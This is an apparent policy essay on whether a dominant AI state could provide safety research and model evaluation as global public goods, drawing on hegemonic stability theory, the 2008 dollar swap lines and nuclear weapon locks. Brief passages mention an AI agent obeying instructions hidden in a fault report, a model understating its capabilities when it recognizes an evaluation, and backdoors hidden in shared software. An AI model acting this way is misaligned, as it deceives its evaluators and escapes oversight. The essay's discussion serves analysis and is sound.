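Eichengreen suggests that a similar process would eventually have undone the gold standard that Britain led. He also considers a slower mechanism, in which a leading country cannot easily devalue, so its exports become too expensive and its industry falls behind. The evidence for this mechanism is much weaker. He concludes more generally that a hegemon's willingness to stabilize the system tends to undermine its ability to keep doing so, and that a monetary system should not depend on something as temporary as one country's dominance.

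Triffin's problem arose because the United States promised to convert dollars into gold, which was scarce. A state that publishes safety research doesn't deplete a reserve in this way, although its competitors may still learn from the research.

### Decline without collapse

In the mid-1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner warned that the world economy would become less stable and less open as American power declined. In 1989 Krasner returned to the prediction with Webb and tested it against the data.

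| | Early 1950s | 1970 | 1980 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of the output of OECD (advanced market) economies | 57.7% | 40.4% | 38.9% | 39.8% |
| US share of world monetary reserves | 50.1% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 14.0% |
| US exports plus imports, relative to US output | 9.8% | 11.2% | 24.5% | 21.7% |
| West German exports plus imports, relative to West German output | 29.4% | 40.1% | 57.1% | 57.5% |

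American power declined, mostly before 1970, but the world economy became more open. World trade grew faster than world output in every period Webb and Krasner examined, by 6.0% a year against 4.3% in the 1970s and by 2.9% against 2.1% from 1980 to 1987. Net international bank credit rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. However, growth slowed, exchange rates became less stable, and the share of American manufactured imports subject to quotas and other non-tariff barriers rose from 6% in 1980 to 13% in 1983. Arab oil exporters failed to impose an embargo in 1967 but succeeded in 1973, when the United States no longer had spare oil to replace theirs. Webb and Krasner still judged that the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open" to fit both the claim that stability requires a hegemon and the claim that the United States had ceased to be one.

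Defenders of the theory can reply that the United States was still a hegemon. Its share of output had stopped falling, and its small share of reserves mattered less than it would for another country, because it issues the money that others hold as reserves. This reply is plausible, but it means that the theory's leading scholars misjudged at the time whether the United States was a hegemon. A test of the theory is weak if nobody can tell beforehand whether its main condition, the presence of a hegemon, holds.

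Another defence is that rules and business interests survive for a time after the power that created them has gone. Webb and Krasner noted that nobody had worked out how long this lag should last, and without a limit the defence could explain away almost any result. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) gives a reason for the lag. In its model, only a hegemon can move the world from trade based on power to trade based on rules, but later leaders without such dominance may keep the rules because they expect to lose the lead and will then want the protection.

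Kindleberger's version of the theory was mainly about crises, and the United States did provide emergency finance when Third World debtors ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Webb and Krasner thought relative gains were perhaps the most important explanation for open trade. The countries that traded freely were nearly all American allies, while Washington restricted trade with the Soviet bloc even at a cost to its own exporters. If they are right, openness depended on an alliance against a common enemy as much as on American economic power.

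### Is free trade a public good?

The political scientist John Conybeare objected in 1984 that free trade is excludable, and so not a public good, because a country can choose whose goods to admit. Free trade also may not be in a hegemon's interest, because a country that buys a large part of the world's exports can use a tariff to push down their price.

Suppose a large country imports 100 units at a price of 10 and then imposes a tariff of 2. Foreign sellers cut their price to 9, domestic buyers pay 11, and imports fall to 90. The government collects 180 and domestic buyers lose about 95, so the country gains 85. Foreign sellers lose 95, which leaves the world as a whole worse off by 10. A small country cannot gain this way, because its purchases don't affect the world price. Conybeare concluded that hegemons may have the strongest reasons to exploit weaker states.

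Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that such critics overstate their case. The calculation above covers one moment, but a hegemon deals with the same countries for decades. If it taxes their goods heavily, they may find other customers or form a customs union with market power of its own. A far-sighted hegemon may therefore keep its tariff down, as a dominant firm keeps its prices low enough to discourage new competitors. Gowa also thought the language of public goods was useful even where the goods are excludable, because it describes real obstacles to free trade, such as each state's uncertainty about what the others will do. Gowa saw the theory's most serious flaw as its neglect of politics among states that have no authority above them.

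Historians have estimated what free trade cost Britain. Donald McCloskey put the loss at no more than 4% of national income, compared with the most profitable tariff. Douglas Irwin put it at about 0.5% in the very short run and very little after that. When he included the tariffs that other countries cut in response to Britain's example, he found that Britain gained. If Irwin is right, free trade was no great sacrifice, so the British case gives little evidence about whether a dominant state will accept large losses to benefit others.

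Conybeare seems right about access to a market, and Gowa about the risks of exploiting it. Conybeare's point matters more for the argument about AI, because a hegemon can withdraw an excludable good from a country that has come to rely on it.

### The dollar swap lines of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a hard case for both sides. European banks had taken out short-term dollar loans to buy American mortgage securities. When lenders stopped renewing the loans, the banks needed dollars that their own central banks could not create.

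The US Federal Reserve supplied dollars abroad through swap lines. It gave a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two agreed to reverse the exchange later at the same rate, with interest paid to the Federal Reserve. The foreign central bank lent the dollars to its own country's banks and bore the loss if any of them failed to repay. By the end of October 2008 the Federal Reserve had lines with 14 central banks, and in December it had more than $500 billion outstanding, which the central banks eventually repaid in full.

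The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines in 2008 were emergency lending of the kind Kindleberger had in mind, on a scale no other country could have matched. But the Federal Reserve chose the recipients. The European Central Bank and the central banks of Britain, Switzerland and Japan could draw without limit, while those of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore could each draw up to $30 billion. Iceland asked for a swap line and did not get one. Iceland, Hungary and Ukraine borrowed instead from the IMF, which attached conditions.

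A swap line is therefore excludable, but the financial stability it produces is largely a public good. Countries without one still benefited when European banks did not have to dump their American assets, though less than countries that could draw dollars. The United States benefited too, since those sales would have pushed down prices in its markets during a crisis that had started there. Triffin's problem did not arise, because the dollar was no longer tied to gold and the Federal Reserve could create as many dollars as it needed. In this field, at least, the United States was still a hegemon long after the decline that alarmed scholars in the 1970s.

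### The Kindleberger trap

The political scientist Joseph Nye used the name "Kindleberger trap" for the danger that a declining power stops supplying global public goods before a rising one is ready to take over. It complements the better-known "Thucydides trap", the danger that the two will go to war. A rising power can therefore cause problems by doing too little as well as by demanding too much.

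Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) argues that both dangers are present today. It says the Trump administration has turned from multilateral engagement to unilateral action and now threatens the system the United States built, while China is neither able nor willing to lead. The United States, the richest country now as in 1929, is again unwilling to lead.

In *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, DeLong, an economist who studied under Kindleberger, argues that American hegemony lasted from 1945 to 2020. A leader needs others to trust that it will follow through, and in his view tariffs on allies, cuts to scientific research and unreliable guarantees have destroyed that trust. He thinks a balance of power among several states is more likely than Chinese hegemony, because China's elite shows no sign of the commitment that British and American foreign-policy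 elites once had.

DeLong's essay is a polemic, and earlier announcements of the end of American hegemony were premature. The change is also uneven. The United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners in 2025, and its funding for the shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities nearly lapsed that April. But the Federal Reserve made its swap lines with five major central banks permanent in 2013, though there has been no panic on the scale of 2008 since, so it is unclear whether it would be as generous in another. The evidence that the United States has become less willing to supply these goods is stronger than the evidence that it can no longer do so. An AI strategy that depends on one leader carries the same risk, because a government can lose interest in safety much faster than its country can lose its technological lead.

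### What two cases can establish

The Marshall Plan and the swap lines show that a dominant state sometimes pays or lends on a very large scale when others cannot, and that other countries benefit. It is harder to establish that dominance caused stability. The American period also included the Cold War alliance and recovery from a world war, while the interwar years, which had no hegemon, were burdened with war debts, reparations and a new political concern with unemployment. There are too few cases to separate the effect of dominance from these other influences.

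Eichengreen's analysis of 1931 shows how hard it is to know whether a hegemon could have prevented the crisis. Britain borrowed $650 million from New York and Paris to defend the pound but still had to abandon gold. If investors had merely panicked, a bigger loan might have saved the pound. If they were reacting to deeper economic trouble, a willing hegemon could only have delayed the collapse. Historians still disagree about which it was, so the standard example of a crisis that lacked a stabilizing hegemon may not show that one would have helped.

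There have been few hegemons to study, but researchers can also look at many smaller decisions. *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 77,000 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. It finds that powerful states sign a disproportionate number, and that two countries with many treaties with the same hegemon trade more with each other than their own treaties would predict. This supports the idea that a hegemon helps other countries cooperate by giving them a common set of policies to align with. But the treaties still involve only a few hegemons, and the idea does not easily explain why treaty-making has fallen sharply since the early 2000s, when the United States had no close rival.

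In their model, a hegemon raises trade and welfare on average, but countries whose preferences differ most from the hegemon's can end up worse off. Those countries adopt the hegemon's policies anyway because everyone else has. This counts against the claim that a leader's supply of public goods leaves other states better off and free to decide for themselves.

The historical premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Britain kept its own market open, and the United States provided aid and emergency credit on a scale no rival could match. The Marshall Plan and the swap lines are the closest precedents for a leading AI state, and both provided direct help to a limited group of countries.

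## Safety research as a shared good

Safety research could reach many more countries than the Marshall Plan or the swap lines did, because a published idea costs almost nothing to copy. But a laboratory needs software, trained people, computing power and a model to work on before it can use the idea, and these are much harder to share.

### What anyone can use

The table applies the two tests of a public good, exclusion and depletion, to five things that safety research produces or needs.

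| | Can a supplier keep outsiders from using it? | Does use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | No | No |
| Open tools | No | No |
| Trained researchers | Partly, through visas, contracts and secrecy rules | Yes |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Access to a frontier model | Yes, unless the developer lets people download it | Only because each use takes computing power |

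Published findings come closest to a public good, although Blomquist and colleagues point out that intellectual property rights can restrict their use for a time. Once published, a finding can spread quickly. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, mention the deep residual network, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. A team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China published it in 2015, and developers around the world adopted it. But a state whose laboratories keep their best results to themselves does not supply those results as a public good.

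Free software also passes both tests, but somebody has to maintain it. Researchers and computers fail the depletion test, because a person who joins one laboratory leaves another, and a chip can run only so many experiments in an hour. According to Bucknall and colleagues, some of the most advanced safety research needs a lot of computing power because the models are so large. Some governments have begun to offer academics publicly funded computers, mainly to encourage domestic research.

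Developers decide how much access outsiders get to their models. A developer can let outsiders send a model questions without releasing its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, but much interpretability research needs the weights. Outsiders can do this research on models that anyone can download, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of credit on the company's own service for safety work on such models. These models trail the frontier by some months, so researchers who depend on them cannot study the most capable systems.

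Suppose a leader publishes a training method that is worth 60 to any country that applies it to its own models. Applying it costs 20 in a country that already has large data centres and 80 in one that would have to build them. The method is free to everyone, but only the countries with data centres will use it. The rest benefit only if the foreign AI systems their citizens use become safer.

### Technical, knowledge and institutional goods

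Blomquist and colleagues sort the possible public goods in AI into three layers. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable systems and the tools and protocols that help make them so. The knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. The institutional layer consists of governance frameworks and the capacity to carry them out.

They find obstacles to sharing technical measures, knowledge and procedures for handling incidents. Anyone can copy a testing tool, but some technical measures also make AI more capable, so competing states will want to guard them. Knowledge becomes more valuable as more people contribute to it, but the experts who can apply it work in a few institutions and regions. A country can adopt another's incident procedures without making them less effective there, but the specialists needed to run them are scarce.

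Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether knowledge is itself a public good or only a means of producing one. If it is itself a public good, a leader supplies it by publishing research. If the good is safe AI, publishing is only a start, because other countries may lack the people and computers to apply the research. The second view seems closer to what the Venice scientists wanted, since they feared accidents and misuse.

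### When safety work makes models more capable

Blomquist and colleagues call the overlap between safety and capability research the "safety-capability paradox". The overlap varies widely between kinds of research.

An incident protocol is a written plan for what staff should do when an AI system misbehaves. It might require an engineer who notices the problem to call a named colleague within the hour. The colleague has authority to cut off the system's internet access or shut it down. The team saves the records before restarting anything, and a reviewer later writes up the cause. Copying this plan would not make a rival's models more capable, but it would probably help the rival handle accidents better, which also makes the leader safer. In the earlier example, the leader would have lost 30 in advantage by sharing, more than the 20 it would have gained. With an incident protocol that loss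 is close to zero, so sharing leaves the leader better off.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is much harder to separate. Bucknall and colleagues use it as their example of a safety technique that also improves performance. It has three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Many people repeat this many times.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. If it gives the answers scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.
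3. Developers then train the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that are honest and harmless and that do what they asked, so the training makes a model both safer and more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an untreated model over 100 times larger. A rival given RLHF as a safety method would also have gained a much better product. For a method like this, the loss from sharing could easily be larger than 20, and the leader would then do better not to share it.

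Researchers have tried to separate the two effects. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University proposed Safe RLHF, in which people judge helpfulness and harm separately. Training then makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit. This makes the trade-off explicit, but a developer with the method can remove the limit and keep the part that makes the model helpful.

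Blomquist and colleagues list several kinds of safety work that are clearly separable from capability research: incident protocols, tools that detect harmful content, tests of safety properties, model auditing tools, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. The work they list as entangled with capability research includes alignment research, reliability improvements, evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning, and scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided.

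Interpretability shows how hard it is to sort whole fields in this way. Blomquist and colleagues use it to illustrate the paradox, because better insight into models could lead to more sophisticated and riskier applications, but they later list interpretability tools among the work that states might credibly separate. Each view could be right for different projects. A tool that helps an inspector trace one wrong answer reveals little, while a general theory of how networks learn would help anyone who trains them. A leader would probably have to judge each project separately.

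Developers also have a reason to describe capability research as safety research, a practice known as "safety-washing". In a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the tests. A government that paid for better scores on these tests could end up paying for more capable models.

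The separable work is useful, and a leader could share most of it while giving up little. But the Venice scientists were especially worried that people would lose control of AI, and alignment and scalable oversight, which address that danger most directly, are on the entangled list.

### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues ask how risky it would be for geopolitical rivals to cooperate on particular kinds of technical safety work. They consider four risks:

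- the work might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone;
- it might help a rival catch up with the leader;
- it might expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure;
- it might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas in which cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters.

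| Area | Advances capabilities for everyone | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

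Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour themselves.

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. If a developer says it trained a model with no more than an agreed amount of computing power, an inspector needs to check that figure but not to learn how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues compare such checks with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow observation flights over their territory using sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector inside a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it, and a partner might build a way of faking compliance into a jointly designed verification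 system. The suggested remedy for tampering is to develop the system in the open and pay people who find flaws.

Shared infrastructure, such as an international computing cluster for safety research, is riskier because a rival could use the same machines for something else, though such misuse might be easier to catch because the partners would share the system. Evaluations can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" helps in testing but also improves its results on many tasks. Tests for chemical, biological or cyber dangers may draw on secret knowledge.

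Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they do not rule out the other two areas they consider. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement, and they assess only the risks. Protocols are easier largely because they contain little that is new, so a leader that shared only protocols would not reveal much. The four areas also leave out most alignment and interpretability research, where the leader has the most to lose by sharing.

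Universities in rival countries already cooperate on AI research. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most common source of foreign co-authors. Most American safety papers still have no foreign author, and the two governments have cooperated much less than their researchers have.

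The study is mainly about rivals working together. A leader that only publishes its results runs less risk of sabotage, because no partner has access to its systems. The recipient may be the suspicious one instead, since it has to trust software that a rival wrote.

### Nuclear locks

The closest precedent is American help with the safety of other countries' nuclear weapons. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines this help, and Bucknall and colleagues draw on that research. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation. Both countries stood to gain, because an unauthorized explosion could have started a war. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

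Later cases went differently. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about the design of American weapons. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million on equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, but withheld the locks. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

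Ding's explanation is based on the technology's complexity. One scientist can describe a simple lock to another in conversation, but a modern lock is part of the weapon's design, and installing it takes practical know-how that people pass on by working together. Sharing a modern lock therefore exposes more and requires more trust. American and Russian weapons scientists developed some of that trust in the 1990s through years of joint projects.

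Relations between the United States and China suggest that such cooperation also depends on politics. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that after the political opening of the early 1970s the United States led in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, while China was a latecomer and eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Cooperation was easier when China was far behind, roughly as the relative-gains argument would predict, but the American lead in AI is already narrow.

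The comparison between nuclear weapon locks and AI safety measures works best for simple measures that a developer can add to a finished system. An incident protocol is like an early lock because the leader can explain it without revealing how its best models work, and the leader benefits when a rival's system stays under control. Alignment methods fit less well because RLHF, for example, also makes a model better at nearly everything people ask of it, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

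Even locks on weapons had some effect on military power, since a government that trusts them can spread its weapons more widely and keep them readier for use. Similarly, Bucknall and colleagues note that advances in AI safety may make a system more suitable for deployment. A rival that can control its models better may therefore deploy them sooner.

Two other differences make AI a harder case. Governments controlled nuclear weapons and the laboratories that designed them, so a president could decide what to share, while most of the relevant AI research belongs to companies. A government with nuclear weapons also usually wants to keep them locked, but someone who downloads an AI model may want to retrain it to remove its safeguards.

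### Who pays for safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, launched the Alignment Project, one of the largest funds for independent safety research, in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million after new partners joined. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. Capacity, a trade publication, reports that the funded projects are in eight countries.

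According to OpenAI, the fund's grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and projects may also receive computing power and expert support. The fund pays for research well beyond Britain, and any findings the researchers publish will be open to everyone. The grant money is a private good, however, and more than nine in ten applications received none of it.

The Alignment Project's published list of supporters includes public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It includes no American or Chinese government body, though either government may fund safety research in other ways. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Under hegemonic stability theory, one would expect the strongest state, the United States, to organize such a fund. Britain, a middle-sized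 country, organized this one with some of the funding coming from American companies.

Charities spend on a similar scale. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a non-profit safety organization. That is about as much as the Alignment Project's total of £27 million, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research organization FAR.AI obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its main supporters.

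Much of this money may rise and fall with the AI industry. Stan connects the next wave of donations to the stock-market listings of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost some 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the main donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Kindleberger wanted a stabilizer that would lend more in downturns, when these donors would tend to give less. A commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter, because safety funding could be worth much less after a crash. That is plausible if a crash also slowed AI development, but research teams that broke up for lack of money would be hard to reassemble.

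Companies also offer access to their models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment in September 2026 to help operators of essential services defend against cyberattacks. It covers subsidized access to the company's cyber models, training and technical support. The commitment is more than 130 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, but it pays for defence rather than safety research, and much of it consists of the company's own products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) says that American operators come first and that the company plans to expand the programme to other countries.

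Access to OpenAI's models resembles the Federal Reserve's swap lines. OpenAI can grant access fairly cheaply, as the Federal Reserve could create dollars, and OpenAI decides who gets access and in what order. Access offered this way is a club good, and a company rather than a government sets the terms.

### Could one leader supply it?

Safety research looks like a best-shot good, since the world needs only one laboratory to find a reliable method and publish it. But nobody knows which approach will work. If each approach has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 65% with ten approaches and 88% with twenty. This is a reason to support many different teams, as the Alignment Project does with its grants in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

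Business Today (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that making advanced AI safe and beneficial "cannot be achieved by any single organisation". That may well be true of the research, but a single state might still be able to pay for it. A rich government could fund many different approaches, including those of teams in other countries. The sums so far are small enough for the United States or China to afford many times over, with sixty projects costing roughly $36 million. Several funders would still be better than one, because a single funder may repeat the same mistake in all its choices.

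Money is therefore probably not the main obstacle. A leading state would also have to persuade or compel its companies to give researchers access to frontier models and computing power, and then let the researchers publish results that might help a rival. It would lose little by publishing protocols and other work that is separable from capabilities, so one leader could plausibly supply these to the world. But a leader could pay for the discovery of alignment methods that also improve performance and still have good reason to keep them secret.

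The United States might compromise by publishing safety research late. If its lead is a matter of months, holding back a method for about that long would remove much of the method's value to a rival trying to catch up. But during those months Chinese developers would be running powerful systems without the method, and an accident in one of them could harm Americans too.

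## Evaluation capacity as a shared good

A government that does no AI safety research still has to decide whether its hospitals and power companies may use AI systems from abroad. To decide well, it needs to know what those systems can and will do. If a leading AI state tested frontier models thoroughly and published its findings, every other country could use those findings without repeating the tests.

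### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluators usually start with a test suite, which is a set of tasks and a method of scoring the answers. Software then sends each task to the model and records the response. A country's evaluation capacity consists of these tools, computing power, model access and expert staff.

| | Can a supplier keep outsiders from using it? | Does use leave less for others? | Type of good |
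|---|---|---|---|
| Published test suite | No | Yes, as models learn the answers | Common |
| Secret test suite | Yes | Hardly | Club |
| Open testing software | No | No | Public |
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Access to an unreleased model | Yes | Only because each use takes computing power | Club |
| Published results | No | No | Public |
| Confidential results | Yes | No | Club |

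A published test suite resembles a common-pool resource, because anyone can use it and use degrades it. Its questions end up in the text that developers use to train their models. Suppose a model can solve 40 of the 100 tasks in a suite. If it has also memorized the answers to half of the other 60, it scores 70. Evaluators therefore keep some tasks private, which makes that part of the suite a club good. They also withhold tasks about biological weapons, because the questions themselves can convey dangerous knowledge.

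Access to unreleased models is the hardest part of evaluation capacity to obtain. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks. Most governments could afford that much work, about half a year of one person's time, but very few could expect Anthropic to give them access.

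The benefits of an evaluation do not spread automatically, unlike those of the swap lines in 2008. Whoever controls the model decides who may test it and often how much of the results others may read.

### A country without a frontier developer

Suppose a country with no frontier developer is considering a new American model for its hospitals. Doctors would use it to summarize patients' records and flag dangerous drug combinations. The health ministry has to decide whether the model is safe enough.

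The ministry would probably start with the developer's report, which might give scores on general medical questions and describe known weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by AI companies or by assessors they have chosen. Government institutes publish research too, but they have concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, so the ministry could not learn from their findings whether the model confuses two drugs with similar names in the local language.

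The ministry could test that itself once the model was on sale. Its doctors could prepare 500 cases from local records, remove the patients' names, and run the model on them with free software. If the model made no dangerous errors, the ministry could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 3/500, or 0.6% (from solving (1 − p)^500 = 0.05 for the error rate p). But hospitals that used the model 100,000 times a year might still see up to 600 dangerous errors. To lower that limit to ten a year, the ministry would need about 30,000 cases without a dangerous error. At ten minutes per case, preparing and running them would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one doctor's work.

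AI for a power grid is harder to test, because the tests have to cover deliberate attacks as well as ordinary mistakes. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a fault report, and an AI agent reading the report might obey them. To find such weaknesses, evaluators have to attack the system themselves, which takes more skill than counting errors.

A model that can recognize an evaluation may also understate its harmful capabilities, as the Singapore Consensus warns (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A customer who can only send the model questions would struggle to detect this. The Singapore Consensus calls for tests that still work on such models and secure access for independent third parties.

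| What the country wants to know | Where it could find out |
|---|---|
| How the model does on general medical questions | The developer's published report |
| How often it makes dangerous errors on local cases | The country's own tests, after release |
| Whether its safeguards withstand a skilled attacker | The developer, or an institute that has tested it |
| Whether it behaves differently under test | An evaluator with access inside the company |
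| What American officials found before release | The US government |
| When the developer will change the model | The developer, under a contract |

The country can use the published report and run the local tests without anyone's permission. For anything more, it has to ask the developer, and it has little to bargain with unless it is a large customer. The European Union has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, but most governments have no such power over a foreign company. Even good test results may not stay useful for long, because the developer can update the model afterward and Washington can cut off access, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

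### The government institutes and their network

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and Japan set up its own in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that all three were technical bodies whose central work was safety evaluations. None had regulatory powers, so they depended on companies' cooperation. The British institute had around £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and about a dozen staff. Spread evenly over seven years, the British funding is nearly twice the American per year. Hegemonic stability theory would predict more funding from the United States, which was home to most of the leading developers.

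Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, a division of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to the British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is still not a member. Some members, such as Kenya and Australia, have no frontier developer,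 so their position is much like that of the country in the example.

The network mainly produces methods. In San Diego, its members met with companies and technical organizations to discuss how to run automated evaluations well. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the centre, reports that the preliminary consensus reflected much of the centre's own work, including draft guidance it had published for comment. NIST adds that the centre will keep advocating American interests in the network. This means that the strongest member hopes to shape the standards everyone uses, though it does not make the guidance less useful to others. The members met again in Seoul in 2026.

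Britain's institute also released Inspect, a program for running evaluations, as free software in 2024. Any country can use it, and the health ministry could use it for its 500 cases. In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta. In a later exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay, and found that safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English, which matters for a hospital whose patients speak Swahili.

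These two exercises tested models that anyone could download, so no company had to admit foreign testers and no government had to reveal what it knew about an unreleased system. That made the exercises easy to share, but the models trail the frontier. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

The American centre has published less as its subject has become more urgent. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior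 officials would move to the White House.

The move could strengthen testing within the government, since companies may cooperate more readily with the White House than with a small division of the Commerce Department. But it is probably a loss for foreign governments, which can't use research that the centre doesn't publish and have more reason to suspect that politics influences the verdicts of officials who work for the president.

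### The unpublished American framework

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. On paper, this comes close to what hegemonic stability theory predicts. The country that hosts the leading developers would test their models early, and people everywhere would benefit if it found a danger and the developer fixed it.

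The administration finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next month. By then Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, had sued over the secrecy, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). In September the nonprofit narrowed its records request to a few categories, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the identity of its "trusted partners".

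On 30 October the government refused to release any of the requested records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. Officials withheld the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged discussions within the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

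One reason to keep parts of such a framework secret is that a developer or an attacker who knew exactly which dangers the government tested for might concentrate on the others. But the refusal also covers the framework's legal authority and participants, and it is harder to see how an attacker could use that information.

The health ministry therefore learns little from the release of an American model. American officials may have tested it and found nothing, found something and accepted the risk, or not tested it at all. Americans are safer if the review works, and foreigners share some of that benefit because they use the same models. But foreigners can't rely on the review when they make their own decisions.

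### What METR could publish about Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, which it compared to an employee's in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also said there that evaluators should be expert and hold no shares in the company they assess. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

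METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This matters to every country because if AI speeds up its own development, governments have less time to prepare.

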